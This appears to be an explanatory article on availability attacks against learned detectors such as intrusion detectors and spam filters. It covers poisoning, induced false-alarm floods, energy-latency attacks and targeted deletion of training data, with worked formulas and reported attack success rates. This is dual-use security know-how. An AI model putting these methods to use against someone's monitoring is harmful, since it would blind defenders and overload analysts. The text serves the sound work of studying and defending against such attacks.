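# Denial-of-service attacks on learned detectors through withheld training data and induced false alarms

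## What a learned detector needs in order to work

A learned detector uses patterns in training data to decide whether an input is acceptable or should raise an alarm. Common examples are spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors. An attacker can defeat a detector by slipping something harmful past it, but can also make it useless to its owners, either by depriving it of the examples it learns from or by causing so many false alarms that its operators ignore it or switch it off. Attacks that make a detector useless are called denial-of-service attacks, by analogy with flooding a website until nobody can reach it. They exploit things that a detector needs even when nobody is attacking it.

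The simplest detectors that watch an organisation's network traffic for intrusions use signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a signature for an e-mail attachment called "freepics.exe", which misses the same file if somebody renames it "freepics2.exe". An anomaly detector instead models normal activity and raises an alarm when an input departs from the model, so it can catch an intrusion that nobody has catalogued. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision of the guide without finishing it, but the 2007 account of how an anomaly detector works still fits current research systems.

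The owners of a learned detector collect traffic, train a model on it, choose a threshold for raising alarms, investigate the alarms, and retrain the model as the network changes.

### Collecting traffic and learning what is normal

Sensors on the network record events, and software turns each event into a list of numbers called features, such as how much data a connection carried or how many logins failed. Recording begins with a training period, which the *Guide* puts at days, sometimes weeks. This period produces a profile, which might show, for example, that web activity takes up an average of 13% of the bandwidth at the network's border during working hours.

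The profile reflects only what occurred while the sensors were recording. If a monthly maintenance job moves very large files and the training period misses it, the next run will look like a serious departure from normal and will probably set off an alarm. The opposite problem, which NIST describes as common, occurs when an intruder is already active during the training period and the profile includes the intrusion as normal. The training data therefore needs to be both representative and reasonably clean. Recording for more days helps make it representative but doesn't guarantee that it is clean.

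*Kitsune* (2018) shows what training looks like in a modern anomaly detector. Its core is a set of autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Each one handles a subset of the features and trains on normal traffic. If an event has *n* features *x₁ … xₙ* and the network's reconstruction is *x̂₁ … x̂ₙ*, the error is

RMSE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)² ).

The error is small for events like those in the training data and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. A final autoencoder takes in the errors of all the others. It has learned which combinations of errors are usual on this network, including the ordinary noise, and it produces a single anomaly score. The score measures unfamiliarity, not harm, so a harmless event of a kind missing from the training data can score as high as an intrusion.

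*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) explains supervised learning using the example of an intrusion detector. The training set consists of pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), where *xᵢ* is an event and *yᵢ* is a label, "normal" or "intrusion". The learning algorithm searches a family of functions for the one that minimizes the total loss, Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where ℓ is a penalty for each wrong prediction. A supervised detector therefore needs examples of both intrusions and normal traffic, and somebody to label them. An anomaly detector avoids most of the labelling but relies on the assumption that its training traffic was normal. Semi-supervised learning falls between the two, with labels for only a small share of the examples.

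Barreno and colleagues point out that a detector trained from scratch on one organisation's network has relatively little data about normal traffic and no chance to learn about a new kind of intrusion before encountering it. Pooling data from many organisations eases the shortage, but an adversary who obtains the shared detector can then test intrusions against it in private.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

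The operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold, and every input that scores above it raises an alarm. Wherever the threshold lies, the detector will flag some harmless inputs (false positives, or false alarms) and let through some harmful ones (false negatives, or misses).

Suppose an operator tries two thresholds on 10,100 recorded events, of which 100 are harmful and 10,000 harmless. The counts are invented for illustration.

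| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events that raise an alarm | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful events that pass (false negatives) | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless events that raise an alarm (false positives) | 300 | 50 |
| Harmless events that pass | 9,700 | 9,950 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 0.5% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm, here 95 or 80 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that do so, 300 or 50 out of 10,000. Each threshold gives one such pair of rates, and the pair is the detector's operating point. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, while improving both at once takes a better model or better features. (Harmful events are usually far rarer in real traffic than in the table, which makes the mixture of alarms much worse than these rates suggest.)

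The better operating point depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The lower threshold catches 15 more intrusions and adds 250 false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that the two errors are not equally harmful, since one is a missed attack and the other an extra investigation. According to NIST, many organisations choose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. That choice leaves them little capacity to handle any further increase in false alarms.

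To set the threshold, the operator needs recorded traffic that was not used for training and that resembles what the detector will process later. Harmless traffic is enough to estimate the false-positive rate, but estimating the detection rate requires some known intrusions, and the operator of an anomaly detector may have very few.

### Alarms and the people who read them

Some systems act on their own alarms by cutting a connection or blocking an address. Most of the remaining work falls to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alarms. An analyst opens the alarm, looks up what else the machine or user was doing, and decides whether to dismiss or escalate it. This can be slow with an anomaly detector because its alarms, unlike those from a signature, don't identify a specific threat, and analysts often find it hard to work out what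 triggered them or to confirm that they are real.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured this step at one such centre, which protects the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its network monitoring produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful intrusion. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, in which the alert correctly matched a security event but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it, such as an old system that needs an outdated version of Java. An analyst who has to check a benign trigger spends as much time on it as on a false alarm.

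Those figures come from a single research facility with an unusually open network, and predefined rules generated the alerts, so the figures don't measure the error rate of learned detectors. They do show the existing workload that a learned detector's alarms would add to. The centre also relied on automation, and from 2020 a router blocked the sources of some alerts without human involvement. Even so, 65% of the recorded successful intrusions took more than one analyst to investigate, and the investigation afterwards lasted 53 days on average.

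Analysts' attention is scarce at this step. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 practitioners, draws on earlier research to describe analysts who spend much of their time manually checking false positives and so are more likely to overlook a real threat. Engineers at the same centres lose time adjusting detection rules to limit false positives. Unless an automatic response has already dealt with the threat, an alarm that nobody has time to open protects the network no better than a missed detection.

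### Drift and retraining

Training assumes that future events will follow the same distribution as the ones the detector trained on, an assumption Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. On a real network this eventually fails, as staff adopt new software, services move, and intruders change their methods. Such change over time in the activity a detector watches is called drift, and it makes old training data less representative.

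*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a change in the joint probability *P*(*x*, *y*) of events *x* and their labels *y*. Since *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y*|*x*), drift can come from either factor. The mix of traffic, *P*(*x*), can shift when a company moves its meetings to video calls, and the relation between traffic and label, *P*(*y*|*x*), can shift when a new type of intrusion makes the old boundary between normal and harmful wrong. Changes in harmless traffic are a common form of drift, and the paper notes that even subtle ones often sharply increase false positives in practice. This can happen without an adversary, but drift is harder to handle when there is one. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, affecting the attacks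 and the background traffic at the same time.

A detector that trains once and then stays fixed will become less accurate over time, so its owners have to rebuild its profile periodically. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to keep up, including retraining from scratch on each new batch of data and updating the existing model in small steps. In online learning, training never stops and each new event can adjust the model. This copes best with gradual change, but it also gives anyone who can send traffic across the network a constant opportunity to influence what the detector learns.

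Full retraining usually performs best when the data are available, but Zha and colleagues argue that storing old traffic is often impractical, that sharing it between sites may expose private information, and that labelling it by hand costs too much at the volumes involved. Updating on recent data alone leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which the model adapts to new traffic and becomes worse at recognising the old. Old patterns often return, and a detector that has forgotten them may flag harmless ones or miss an intrusion it used to catch. Zha and colleagues' design tries to work around the shortage of stored and labelled data. It groups recent traffic by its position in the model's internal representation, looks for an unusual number of outliers, and updates the model only when it finds drift. It needs no labels for this check and no stored history.

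A detector can also label its own data, but then its mistakes feed back into training. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites work on a self-updating malware detector that got worse in this way, and other work showing that continuous retraining depends on which samples get labels and how. For many organisations, the best source of trustworthy labels is analysts' verdicts on past alarms. A team too busy to investigate its alarms produces few verdicts, which can later leave the detector short of training data.

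### Where an attacker can interfere

The two best-known attacks on learned detectors, poisoning and evasion, occur at different points in this cycle. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the detector learns the wrong thing. For example, an intruder might increase malicious activity so slowly that a continuously updated profile absorbs it as normal. Evasion means changing a harmful input at run time so that a trained detector misses it. NIST (2025) classifies poisoning as a training-stage attack and evasion as a deployment-stage attack.

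An attacker may want to make a detector unusable rather than fool it about one intrusion. Barreno and colleagues asked in 2006 whether an adversary could degrade a learning system until its administrators were forced to disable it. A detector needs representative examples to train on and to set its threshold, and it needs new ones each time the network changes. Its alarms must also be few enough to investigate and credible enough to be worth the time. An attacker who cuts off the examples leaves the detector with an outdated or incomplete model of normal behavior, and one who triggers a flood of false alarms can lead staff to ignore even a well-trained detector.

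## How availability attacks differ from evasion

An attacker who wants a detector switched off has different needs from one who wants it to miss a single intrusion. Much of the vocabulary for this difference comes from a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues. Later researchers kept its terms but changed the meaning of "availability", so an attack can count as an availability attack in one classification but not in another.

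### Influence, specificity and security violation

Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for actions against the learning system and "intrusion" for actions against the computers it protects. They classify attacks along three axes.

Influence concerns whether the attacker changes what the detector learns. A causative attack works through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished detector, or studies it offline, to find its errors. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) widened the exploratory category to any attack that exploits the detector's mistakes without affecting its training, so the two terms roughly correspond to training-time and run-time attacks.

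Specificity is a continuous scale from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. A targeted attacker cares about one input or a small set, such as a particular exploit, while an indiscriminate attacker is satisfied with any member of a broad class, such as any intrusion that gets through.

The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, in which the detector classifies intrusions as normal, from availability attacks, in which it makes so many errors that nobody can use it. Evasion is an integrity attack carried out at run time. This axis is independent of the others, so an availability attack can be as narrow as an attempt to lock out one person. The table below reproduces the availability column from the 2006 paper and adds the spam-filter examples from 2010.

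| Type of attack | Availability goal (2006) | Spam-filter example (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time, targeted | "Create sufficient errors to make system unusable for one person or service" | Mis-train the filter to block a certain message |
| Training-time, indiscriminate | "Create sufficient errors to make learner unusable" | Mis-train the filter to block normal e-mail broadly |
| Run-time | "Find a set of points misclassified by the learner" | Flood one inbox, or any of several, with unwanted replies |

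At run time, an attacker who finds inputs that the detector gets wrong must still send enough of them to make it unusable. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 example of a run-time availability attack involves no classification error. A spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam campaign, and the victim receives the bounce messages, vacation replies and angry responses. None of these is spam, so the filter is right to let them in, but the victim can no longer find the mail that matters. Barreno and colleagues wrote that run-time availability attacks on the learning components themselves were uncommon, and suspected that an attacker with no influence over training had easier ways to cause a denial of service.

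### Three definitions of availability

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes "so many classification errors, both false negatives and false positives," that the detector becomes effectively unusable. They called this a broader class than integrity attacks, which involve only false negatives.

By 2010 most of the same researchers had narrowed the idea. Barreno and colleagues wrote that availability attacks cause denial of service "usually via false positives", which they derived from two security goals. A classifier should keep attackers away from the system's assets, which it fails to do when it misses an attack. It should also keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, and false positives violate this goal because a filter that rejects legitimate mail denies service to its users.

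That reasoning fits a system that blocks whatever it flags. An intrusion detector that only raises alarms doesn't deny anyone service when it flags a harmless event. The harm comes later, when analysts spend time on the false alarm. The 2010 definition therefore applies to such a detector only if the people who read its alarms count as part of the system.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses both versions. Its list of attack types repeats the 2006 wording almost exactly, but the explanation that follows describes an availability violation as a denial of service in which the filter wrongly rejects harmless inputs. If a detector's false alarms and misses both rise sharply, that is the standard case of an availability attack under the 2006 wording, while the later wording would count only the false alarms.

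*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that NIST published in March 2025, defines an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's or processes' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. The attacker may act during training or after deployment, but the effects usually appear after deployment. This definition does not mention errors, but it covers delay, which the Berkeley definitions do not mention.

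For poisoning, however, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by breadth. They say that availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, and they classify poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs as an integrity attack. This partly merges breadth with type of harm, which the Berkeley scheme treats as separate axes.

### Where each attack moves the operating point

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at different thresholds. An attack can give the detector a combination of rates that is not on this curve.

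The table below starts from the higher threshold in the earlier example, with the same 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless events. The figures for the two attacks are also invented.

| | No attack | Evasion | Induced false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events that raise an alarm | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Harmless events that raise an alarm | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
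| Share of alarms that are real | 62% | 44% | 7% |

On a plot of detection rate against false alarm rate, evasion moves the detector's point straight down, because the attacker has disguised half of the intrusions that used to raise an alarm and harmless traffic is unchanged. Induced false alarms move the point to the right. The detector still flags as many intrusions as before, but an analyst now has to open more than 13 alarms on average to find a real intrusion, up from fewer than two.

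An attack that causes both kinds of error, as in the 2006 definition, moves the point down and to the right. If the point reaches the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, a harmful event is no more likely to raise an alarm than a harmless one, so an alarm gives no information about whether an event is harmful.

A run-time attack and a poisoning attack can produce the same shift on this plot for different reasons. A run-time attacker leaves the model unchanged, so the detector treats everyone else's traffic as before, and the point moves only because the attacker's own inputs count in the totals. Poisoning changes the model, so it can also change the verdict on inputs the attacker never touched.

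If the operator responds to a flood of false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, the detector will miss more intrusions, even when the attacker disguises none of them.

### Errors, access, victims and visibility

An evader can succeed by getting a single intrusion past the detector. If the attacker in the example disguises one intrusion that the detector used to catch, the attack succeeds completely, even though the detection rate falls only from 80% to 79%.

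Making a detector unusable generally takes many errors. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that even a 10% false-positive rate makes a spam filter unusable, though this figure is their judgement, not a measurement of when people give up on a filter. A targeted availability attack can need far fewer errors, since an attacker who wants to block one particular message only needs the filter to misclassify that message as spam.

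The two attacks also differ in the attacker's access. An evader may know the deployed model in full or may only be able to query it and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In network security, an evader also has to keep the intrusion working, which rules out many of the changes that succeed on images. An attacker who only wants a false alarm has more freedom, because the input doesn't have to do anything else.

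Poisoning for availability requires control over part of the training data. Mislabelling examples is a simple method, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it may require a large percentage of poisoned samples. The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. In the spam-filter attacks that Barreno and colleagues described in 2010, the attacker's messages entered the training set correctly labelled as spam, but they were full of ordinary words, which the filter learned to treat as signs of spam. The researchers argue that an attacker who could also get messages labelled as legitimate would find integrity attacks easier but would gain little for an availability attack.

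Availability attacks and evasion can harm different people. A missed intrusion harms the organisation that the detector protects and those who depend on it. False positives also harm people whose legitimate activity the system rejects, and these people may be the attacker's real target. In one of the 2010 examples, a merchant wants an intrusion detector to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store. In another, the attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate host, and a system that automatically blocks the sources of intrusions cuts that host off. The detector correctly identifies the intrusions but attributes them to the wrong sender. When the system blocks nothing automatically, the burden falls mainly on the analysts.

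A successful evasion raises no alarm, so the detector's owners may never learn of it. Availability poisoning is easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues write that monitoring standard performance metrics, such as precision, recall and accuracy, usually reveals it because those metrics fall by a large amount. They add that waiting until testing or deployment to detect the poisoning may be undesirable, which is why many defences act during training.

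This advantage depends on having reliable labels. An operator with few known intrusions can't measure recall (the detection rate) well. A flood of crafted inputs at run time doesn't change the model, so its metrics on a stored test set stay the same. The number of alarms will make it obvious that something is wrong, but the operator may still not recognise an attack, because ordinary drift also raises false positives, and a sudden rise caused by a new software package looks much like one caused by an adversary.

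An availability attacker also has less need to hide the detector's failure than an evader, who depends on it going unnoticed. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that an unnoticed failure can be more dangerous than a noticed one, but that users who notice a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it. An attacker who wants the detector switched off is trying to cause that loss of confidence.

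The distinction is less clear in practice, because failed evasion attempts can also take up analysts' time. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate legitimate web pages to steal information. The detector sent images it was uncertain about to security analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these images and identified 100 adversarial examples, most of which relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring. The attackers were trying to get past the detector, but their images also added to the analysts' queue.

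### Cases on the boundary

#### A flood that covers an intrusion

An attacker might trigger thousands of false alarms and break in while the analysts are busy. The aim is the same as in evasion, but the detector may have flagged the intrusion correctly, with the alarm left unread among the others. The attack raises the false-alarm rate without lowering the detection rate. It makes sense to call this an availability attack because it makes the detector unusable, whatever the attacker does afterwards.

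A spammer can make a filter reject so much legitimate mail that the user disables it and then sees the spam. Barreno and colleagues (2010) classify this as an availability attack, even though the spammer's final aim is to deliver advertisements. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) likewise describe junk data that causes so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off, and they call this an exploratory availability attack. They also call it a "red herring" attack. Huang and colleagues use that name for a different attack, carried out at training time, that makes a virus detector learn irrelevant features and miss later infections.

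False alarms induced at run time have no obvious place in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Under availability, they list various forms of poisoning and attacks that slow a model down. They classify evasion as a violation of integrity and describe it as changing an input's classification to any class the attacker chooses. Read literally, this includes altering a harmless input so that it raises an alarm. Their definition of availability would also cover a flood of such inputs, but they don't list that attack under it.

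#### One user locked out

If a detector starts to flag everything one employee does, that employee loses access while everyone else can carry on. Barreno and colleagues classify this as a targeted availability attack and list it explicitly in their table. In the NIST taxonomy, the classification depends on which passage one follows. The employee's loss of timely and reliable access suggests an availability attack, but the attacker has changed the model's answers for only a few inputs, which suggests targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity attack.

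The Berkeley classification seems better here because it describes what happened to the person affected. The case also limits the claim that availability poisoning shows up in performance metrics. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 harmless events in the earlier example belong to this employee and none used to raise an alarm. If the detector now flags all 20, its overall false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. Few operators would investigate a change that small, so a complaint from the employee is more likely to reveal the problem.

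#### Right answers that arrive too late

In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends a model inputs that defeat the optimisations the model and its hardware use to reduce computation. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this causes longer delays, hotter hardware and a massive increase in energy use. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model. Researchers have developed such attacks for neural networks across many tasks in computer vision and language processing, but this doesn't establish how well they would work against an intrusion detector.

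Slowing a detector down can stop it from catching intrusions in time. Suppose a detector needs 10 milliseconds to score an ordinary event, so it can handle 100 a second. An attacker who finds inputs that take 100 milliseconds each can occupy it completely by sending ten a second. Ordinary events then have to wait, and an alarm may arrive after the intruder has finished. If the system lets events through unexamined to keep up, it will also miss intrusions that the model would have recognised.

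The scores that the model does produce may all still be correct, in which case its operating point on those events doesn't change. This isn't an availability attack under the 2006 definition, which requires classification errors, but it is under NIST's, because access is no longer timely. Barreno and colleagues in the Berkeley group described a case of this kind in 2010. Spam filters that analyse images can take much longer than filters that only read text, so an attacker could delay or perhaps block legitimate mail by sending many e-mails with images. They discussed this under availability, and the word "usually" in their definition allows for it.

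#### Poisoning that aims at misses

The NIST taxonomy puts two attacks on anomaly detectors under availability poisoning although both aim to get something past the detector. One is the attack that Kloft and Laskov analysed. Their detector computes the mean **c** of its training points and raises an alarm for any new point **x** that is farther from it than a fixed radius *r*:

‖**x** − **c**‖ > *r*.

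The detector keeps learning from new data, and the attacker sends points that lie just inside its radius around the mean, on the side nearest the planned intrusion. The detector accepts each point as normal, and each one pulls the mean a little closer to the intrusion, until the intrusion falls inside the radius. Kloft and Laskov call this a "causative integrity attack". They also study an attacker who can cause only a limited rate of false positives, because too many would expose the attack. An availability attack, by contrast, works by causing false alarms.

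The other attack targets industrial control systems, which run physical processes such as water treatment. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, assume that the attacker controls one or more sensors and that the detector periodically retrains on recent readings that raised no alarm. The attacker gradually shifts the false readings until the detector accepts a planned attack as normal. That attack might be to report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that it overflows.

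Kravchik and colleagues count poisoning as successful only if the detector misses the planned attack and raises no false alarms on normal data. They enforce the second condition with a constraint in the optimisation that keeps the anomaly scores of both the poisoned samples and a separate set of normal data below the alarm threshold. An attack that made the detector unusable would therefore fail.

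Every integrity attack would count as an availability attack if we defended NIST's placement by arguing that a detector that misses intrusions isn't giving reliable service. That argument also conflicts with the statement by Vassilev and colleagues that availability poisoning degrades a model indiscriminately. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of attack by what the attacker wants. In their example, an attacker adds extra traffic to one route through a network during training, so that the detector learns to expect large fluctuations there and overlooks a later denial-of-service attack along the same route. They call this an integrity attack even though it greatly increases the detector's misses.

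Their approach also works better for the centroid and industrial-control attacks. This matters in practice because routine performance monitoring can miss such poisoning, although someone who relied on NIST's placement might expect monitoring to expose it. If the attacker keeps normal data below the threshold, the false-positive rate does not change, and the detection rate will reveal the problem only if the operator tests the detector on something similar to the planned attack.

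### Removed training data

An attacker might also damage a detector by deleting training examples or preventing sensors from recording them. Both methods fit easily into the older classification by Barreno and colleagues, which defines a causative attack as any that alters training through influence over the training data. If the detector then raises alarms on harmless activity that it never had a chance to learn, this is a training-time availability attack.

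Vassilev and colleagues describe control of training data more narrowly. In their account of poisoning and their list of attackers' capabilities, the attacker takes control of part of the data by "inserting or modifying" samples. Their glossary uses broader wording, in which the attacker controls some or all of the data. That could include deleting it, but none of the attack classes they list consists of removing data. They also leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity classifications, so their taxonomy might not cover an attacker who cuts the connection between a sensor and the training database, even if the resulting detector is useless.

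An attacker can sometimes remove training data by adding more. Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who can add training data but can't change what is already there. However, their detector keeps a fixed number of examples, and under one of the rules they consider, each new example replaces the oldest. If the detector keeps 1,000 examples and accepts 300 from the attacker, it loses 300 older ones, or 30% of its examples of normal activity, even though the attacker has no permission to delete anything.

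## Withholding training examples

Losing training examples can harm a detector much more when an attacker chooses which ones to delete than when the same number are lost by accident. If a faulty disk destroys records regardless of what they contain, the surviving records are a smaller but still representative sample of normal activity. An attacker can make the sample unrepresentative by deleting only a small share of the records.

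### Setting a threshold from fewer examples

An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 1% can score *n* harmless events that the model did not train on and set the alarm threshold at the *k*-th highest score, where *k* is 1% of *n*. The false-positive rate over all future harmless events depends on which events were in the sample, so it will rarely be exactly 1%.

To see how far off it can be, take each event in the sample and consider the probability that a new harmless event would score higher. If the scores are independent and continuous, this probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The *k*-th highest score has the *k*-th smallest of these *n* probabilities, which is also the true false-positive rate at that threshold. The *k*-th smallest of *n* independent uniform values follows a beta distribution, so

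true false-positive rate ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*),

with mean *k*/(*n* + 1) and variance *k*(*n* + 1 − *k*) / ((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)). *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the same distribution in slightly different notation.

| Harmless events in the sample (*n*) | *k* | Average true rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the true rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.1 points | practically none |
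| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.3 points | about 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 point | 13% |

With 10,000 events, the operator gets very nearly the intended rate. With 100, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and about one time in eight the true rate is more than double the target. On a network with 10,000 harmless events a day, that means over 200 false alarms instead of 100. With 100 events, there is also an almost 10% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%, in which case the threshold is so high that the detector will probably miss more intrusions.

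The formula probably understates the problem on a real network. Events from the same machine or the same hour tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent ones.

In every row of the table the average stays at about 1%, because random loss adds uncertainty without pushing the rate up or down. Chosen deletions do push it. If an attacker deletes the *d* highest-scoring events and the operator sets the threshold on the rest, aiming for a rate of α, the true rate becomes about

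α + (1 − α) *d*/*n*.

With 10,000 training events and a 1% target false-positive rate, deleting the 100 highest-scoring events raises the rate to about 2%. Deleting about 910 raises it to 10%, the level at which Barreno and colleagues judged a spam filter unusable. Losing 910 events at random would leave the average rate at 1% and barely change its spread. To raise the threshold enough to halve the false-positive rate, and so perhaps let more intrusions through, the attacker would have to delete the 5,000 lowest-scoring events.

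This calculation keeps the model fixed, but training on less data can also make a model worse. In *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of harmless examples available to several detectors on CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. One was an autoencoder, the kind of network used in Kitsune. Its false-positive rate was 42.4% with 1,000 harmless examples and 40.6% with 5,000, but 1.1% with 10,000 and 1.2% with 20,000.

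The sudden improvement between 5,000 and 10,000 harmless examples may partly come from the set-up, because the researchers tuned the autoencoder on training sets with 10,000 and kept those settings for the smaller ones. The figures also vary between runs. In the paper's main comparison, the autoencoder's rate with 10,000 harmless examples and the same number of attack examples is 3.8%, still far below 40%. The detector that Wilkie and colleagues propose, which compares each event with labelled examples of both harmless and malicious traffic, was less affected by small training sets, and its rate stayed below 0.5% even with 1,000 harmless examples.

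An operator with a separate supply of harmless traffic could set the threshold as described above and keep the false-positive rate near 1%, even with a badly trained autoencoder. The poor training would then lead to missed intrusions.

### Removing a rare behaviour

A detector can have plenty of data and still lack one kind of event. Suppose a harmless behaviour, such as a particular backup job, makes up 0.1% of events. The probability that a random sample of *n* events doesn't contain it at all is

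(1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is about 0.005% for *n* = 10,000 and 37% for *n* = 1,000. If a network has 50 such behaviours, a sample of 1,000 events will miss about 18 of them on average, while a sample of 10,000 will almost always include all 50.

An attacker who can choose which examples to delete needs to delete only a few. The 10,000 events contain about ten instances of the backup job, and deleting those ten removes the job from the training data. Someone deleting at random would have to delete about 93% of the data for an even chance of removing all ten. Once retrained, the detector may flag the backup job every time it runs, unless the job is similar enough to other activity in the training data to score as normal.

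Deleting one behaviour from the training data will not normally cause many false alarms. If the backup job still makes up 0.1% of events, flagging all of it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate, or ten false alarms for every 10,000 harmless events. To add ten points, the attacker would have to remove behaviours that make up at least 10% of the data. The exception is a behaviour that is rare in training but common later. If a job accounts for ten training events but 5% of traffic at the end of the quarter, deleting those ten events could add up to five points when the job matters most. Even a few false alarms can amount to a targeted availability attack if they all concern one person's work and the system blocks what it flags.

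The effect also depends on whether the attacker can reach the data the operator uses to set the threshold. Suppose the backup job is missing from the training data but appears ten times among the 10,000 events used for the threshold. Those ten events will get high scores and may take up ten of the top 100 places. The threshold then rises slightly, and the total false-positive rate stays at about 1%. The detector still flags the backup job every time, but it flags fewer other harmless events and may miss a few more intrusions.

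Gaps like these cause false alarms on real computers even when nobody deletes anything. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained five provenance-based detectors on one day of logs from a computer whose activity changed constantly, then tested them on the following week. Such detectors use system logs to build a graph of how programs, files and network connections affect one another. Three of the five had false-positive rates above 23%.

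Some of the false alarms came from activities absent from the training data, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. Others came from new file names, addresses or command-line parameters. In two of the detectors, Magic and Flash, about half of the false alarms came from activities that were rare in the training data. An attacker may therefore not have to delete every instance of a behaviour, because leaving only a few could have a similar effect.

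In another test, Xiao and colleagues replaced the training data from a real user's computer with data from a test machine that had recorded only system startup. The false-positive rate of one detector, Kairos, rose from 26% to 95%, and that of another, Nodlink, from 13% to 75%. Missing behaviour may not explain all of these increases, since the data came from different machines and the real user's logs included an intruder's activity. A third detector, Orthrus, rarely raised alarms at all. Its false-positive rate stayed below 0.1% with either training set, but it also failed to detect any of the 16 malicious items in the test data.

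### Changing one chosen prediction

Research on deliberate deletion has mostly studied supervised classifiers and how few training examples must be removed to change a particular prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, wanted to help people contest a model's decisions. If a decision depends on a handful of examples that someone can show are irrelevant or wrongly labelled, there is a case for overturning it. Testing every subset would take far too long, so they used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how removing an example would change a prediction. For simple text classifiers, they could often find a relatively small set of examples whose removal would flip the prediction.

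Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, had already used deletion as an attack. Their attacker can see the training set, chooses one input outside it that the model classifies correctly, and tries to make the model give that input a particular wrong label. The attacker can only delete training examples, up to the square root of their number. In the experiments with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the training set contained 400 images of two digits, and the attacker deleted 20 (5%).

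The researchers tried three ways of choosing what to delete:

- The nearest-neighbour method deletes the examples closest to the chosen input, except those that already have the wrong label the attacker wants. These neighbours help to hold the model's boundary in place, and without them the other class can spread over the chosen input.
- The greedy method retrains the model without each example in turn, deletes the one whose absence helps the attacker most, and then starts again. Deleting 20 examples out of 400 in this way takes about 7,800 rounds of training.
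- The genetic method starts with two random sets of examples to delete, combines them and makes random changes. It keeps the two most effective sets for the next round.

The greedy and genetic methods need a model to test deletions on. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's exact model has to use a substitute, and the deletions that work on the substitute may not work on the victim's.

Barash and colleagues attacked nine kinds of learner, from decision trees to deep image classifiers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on their simplest dataset, 400 artificial points in two dimensions. Each figure is the average of 50 trials using the most successful method they report for that case.

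| Learner | Attacker knows the exact model | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Small neural network | 88% | 65% |
| Support vector machine | 87% | 48% |
| Naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |

The decision tree's figures look odd because they come from different methods. The 90% is for the nearest-neighbour method, which needs no knowledge of the tree, and the 85% is for the genetic method.

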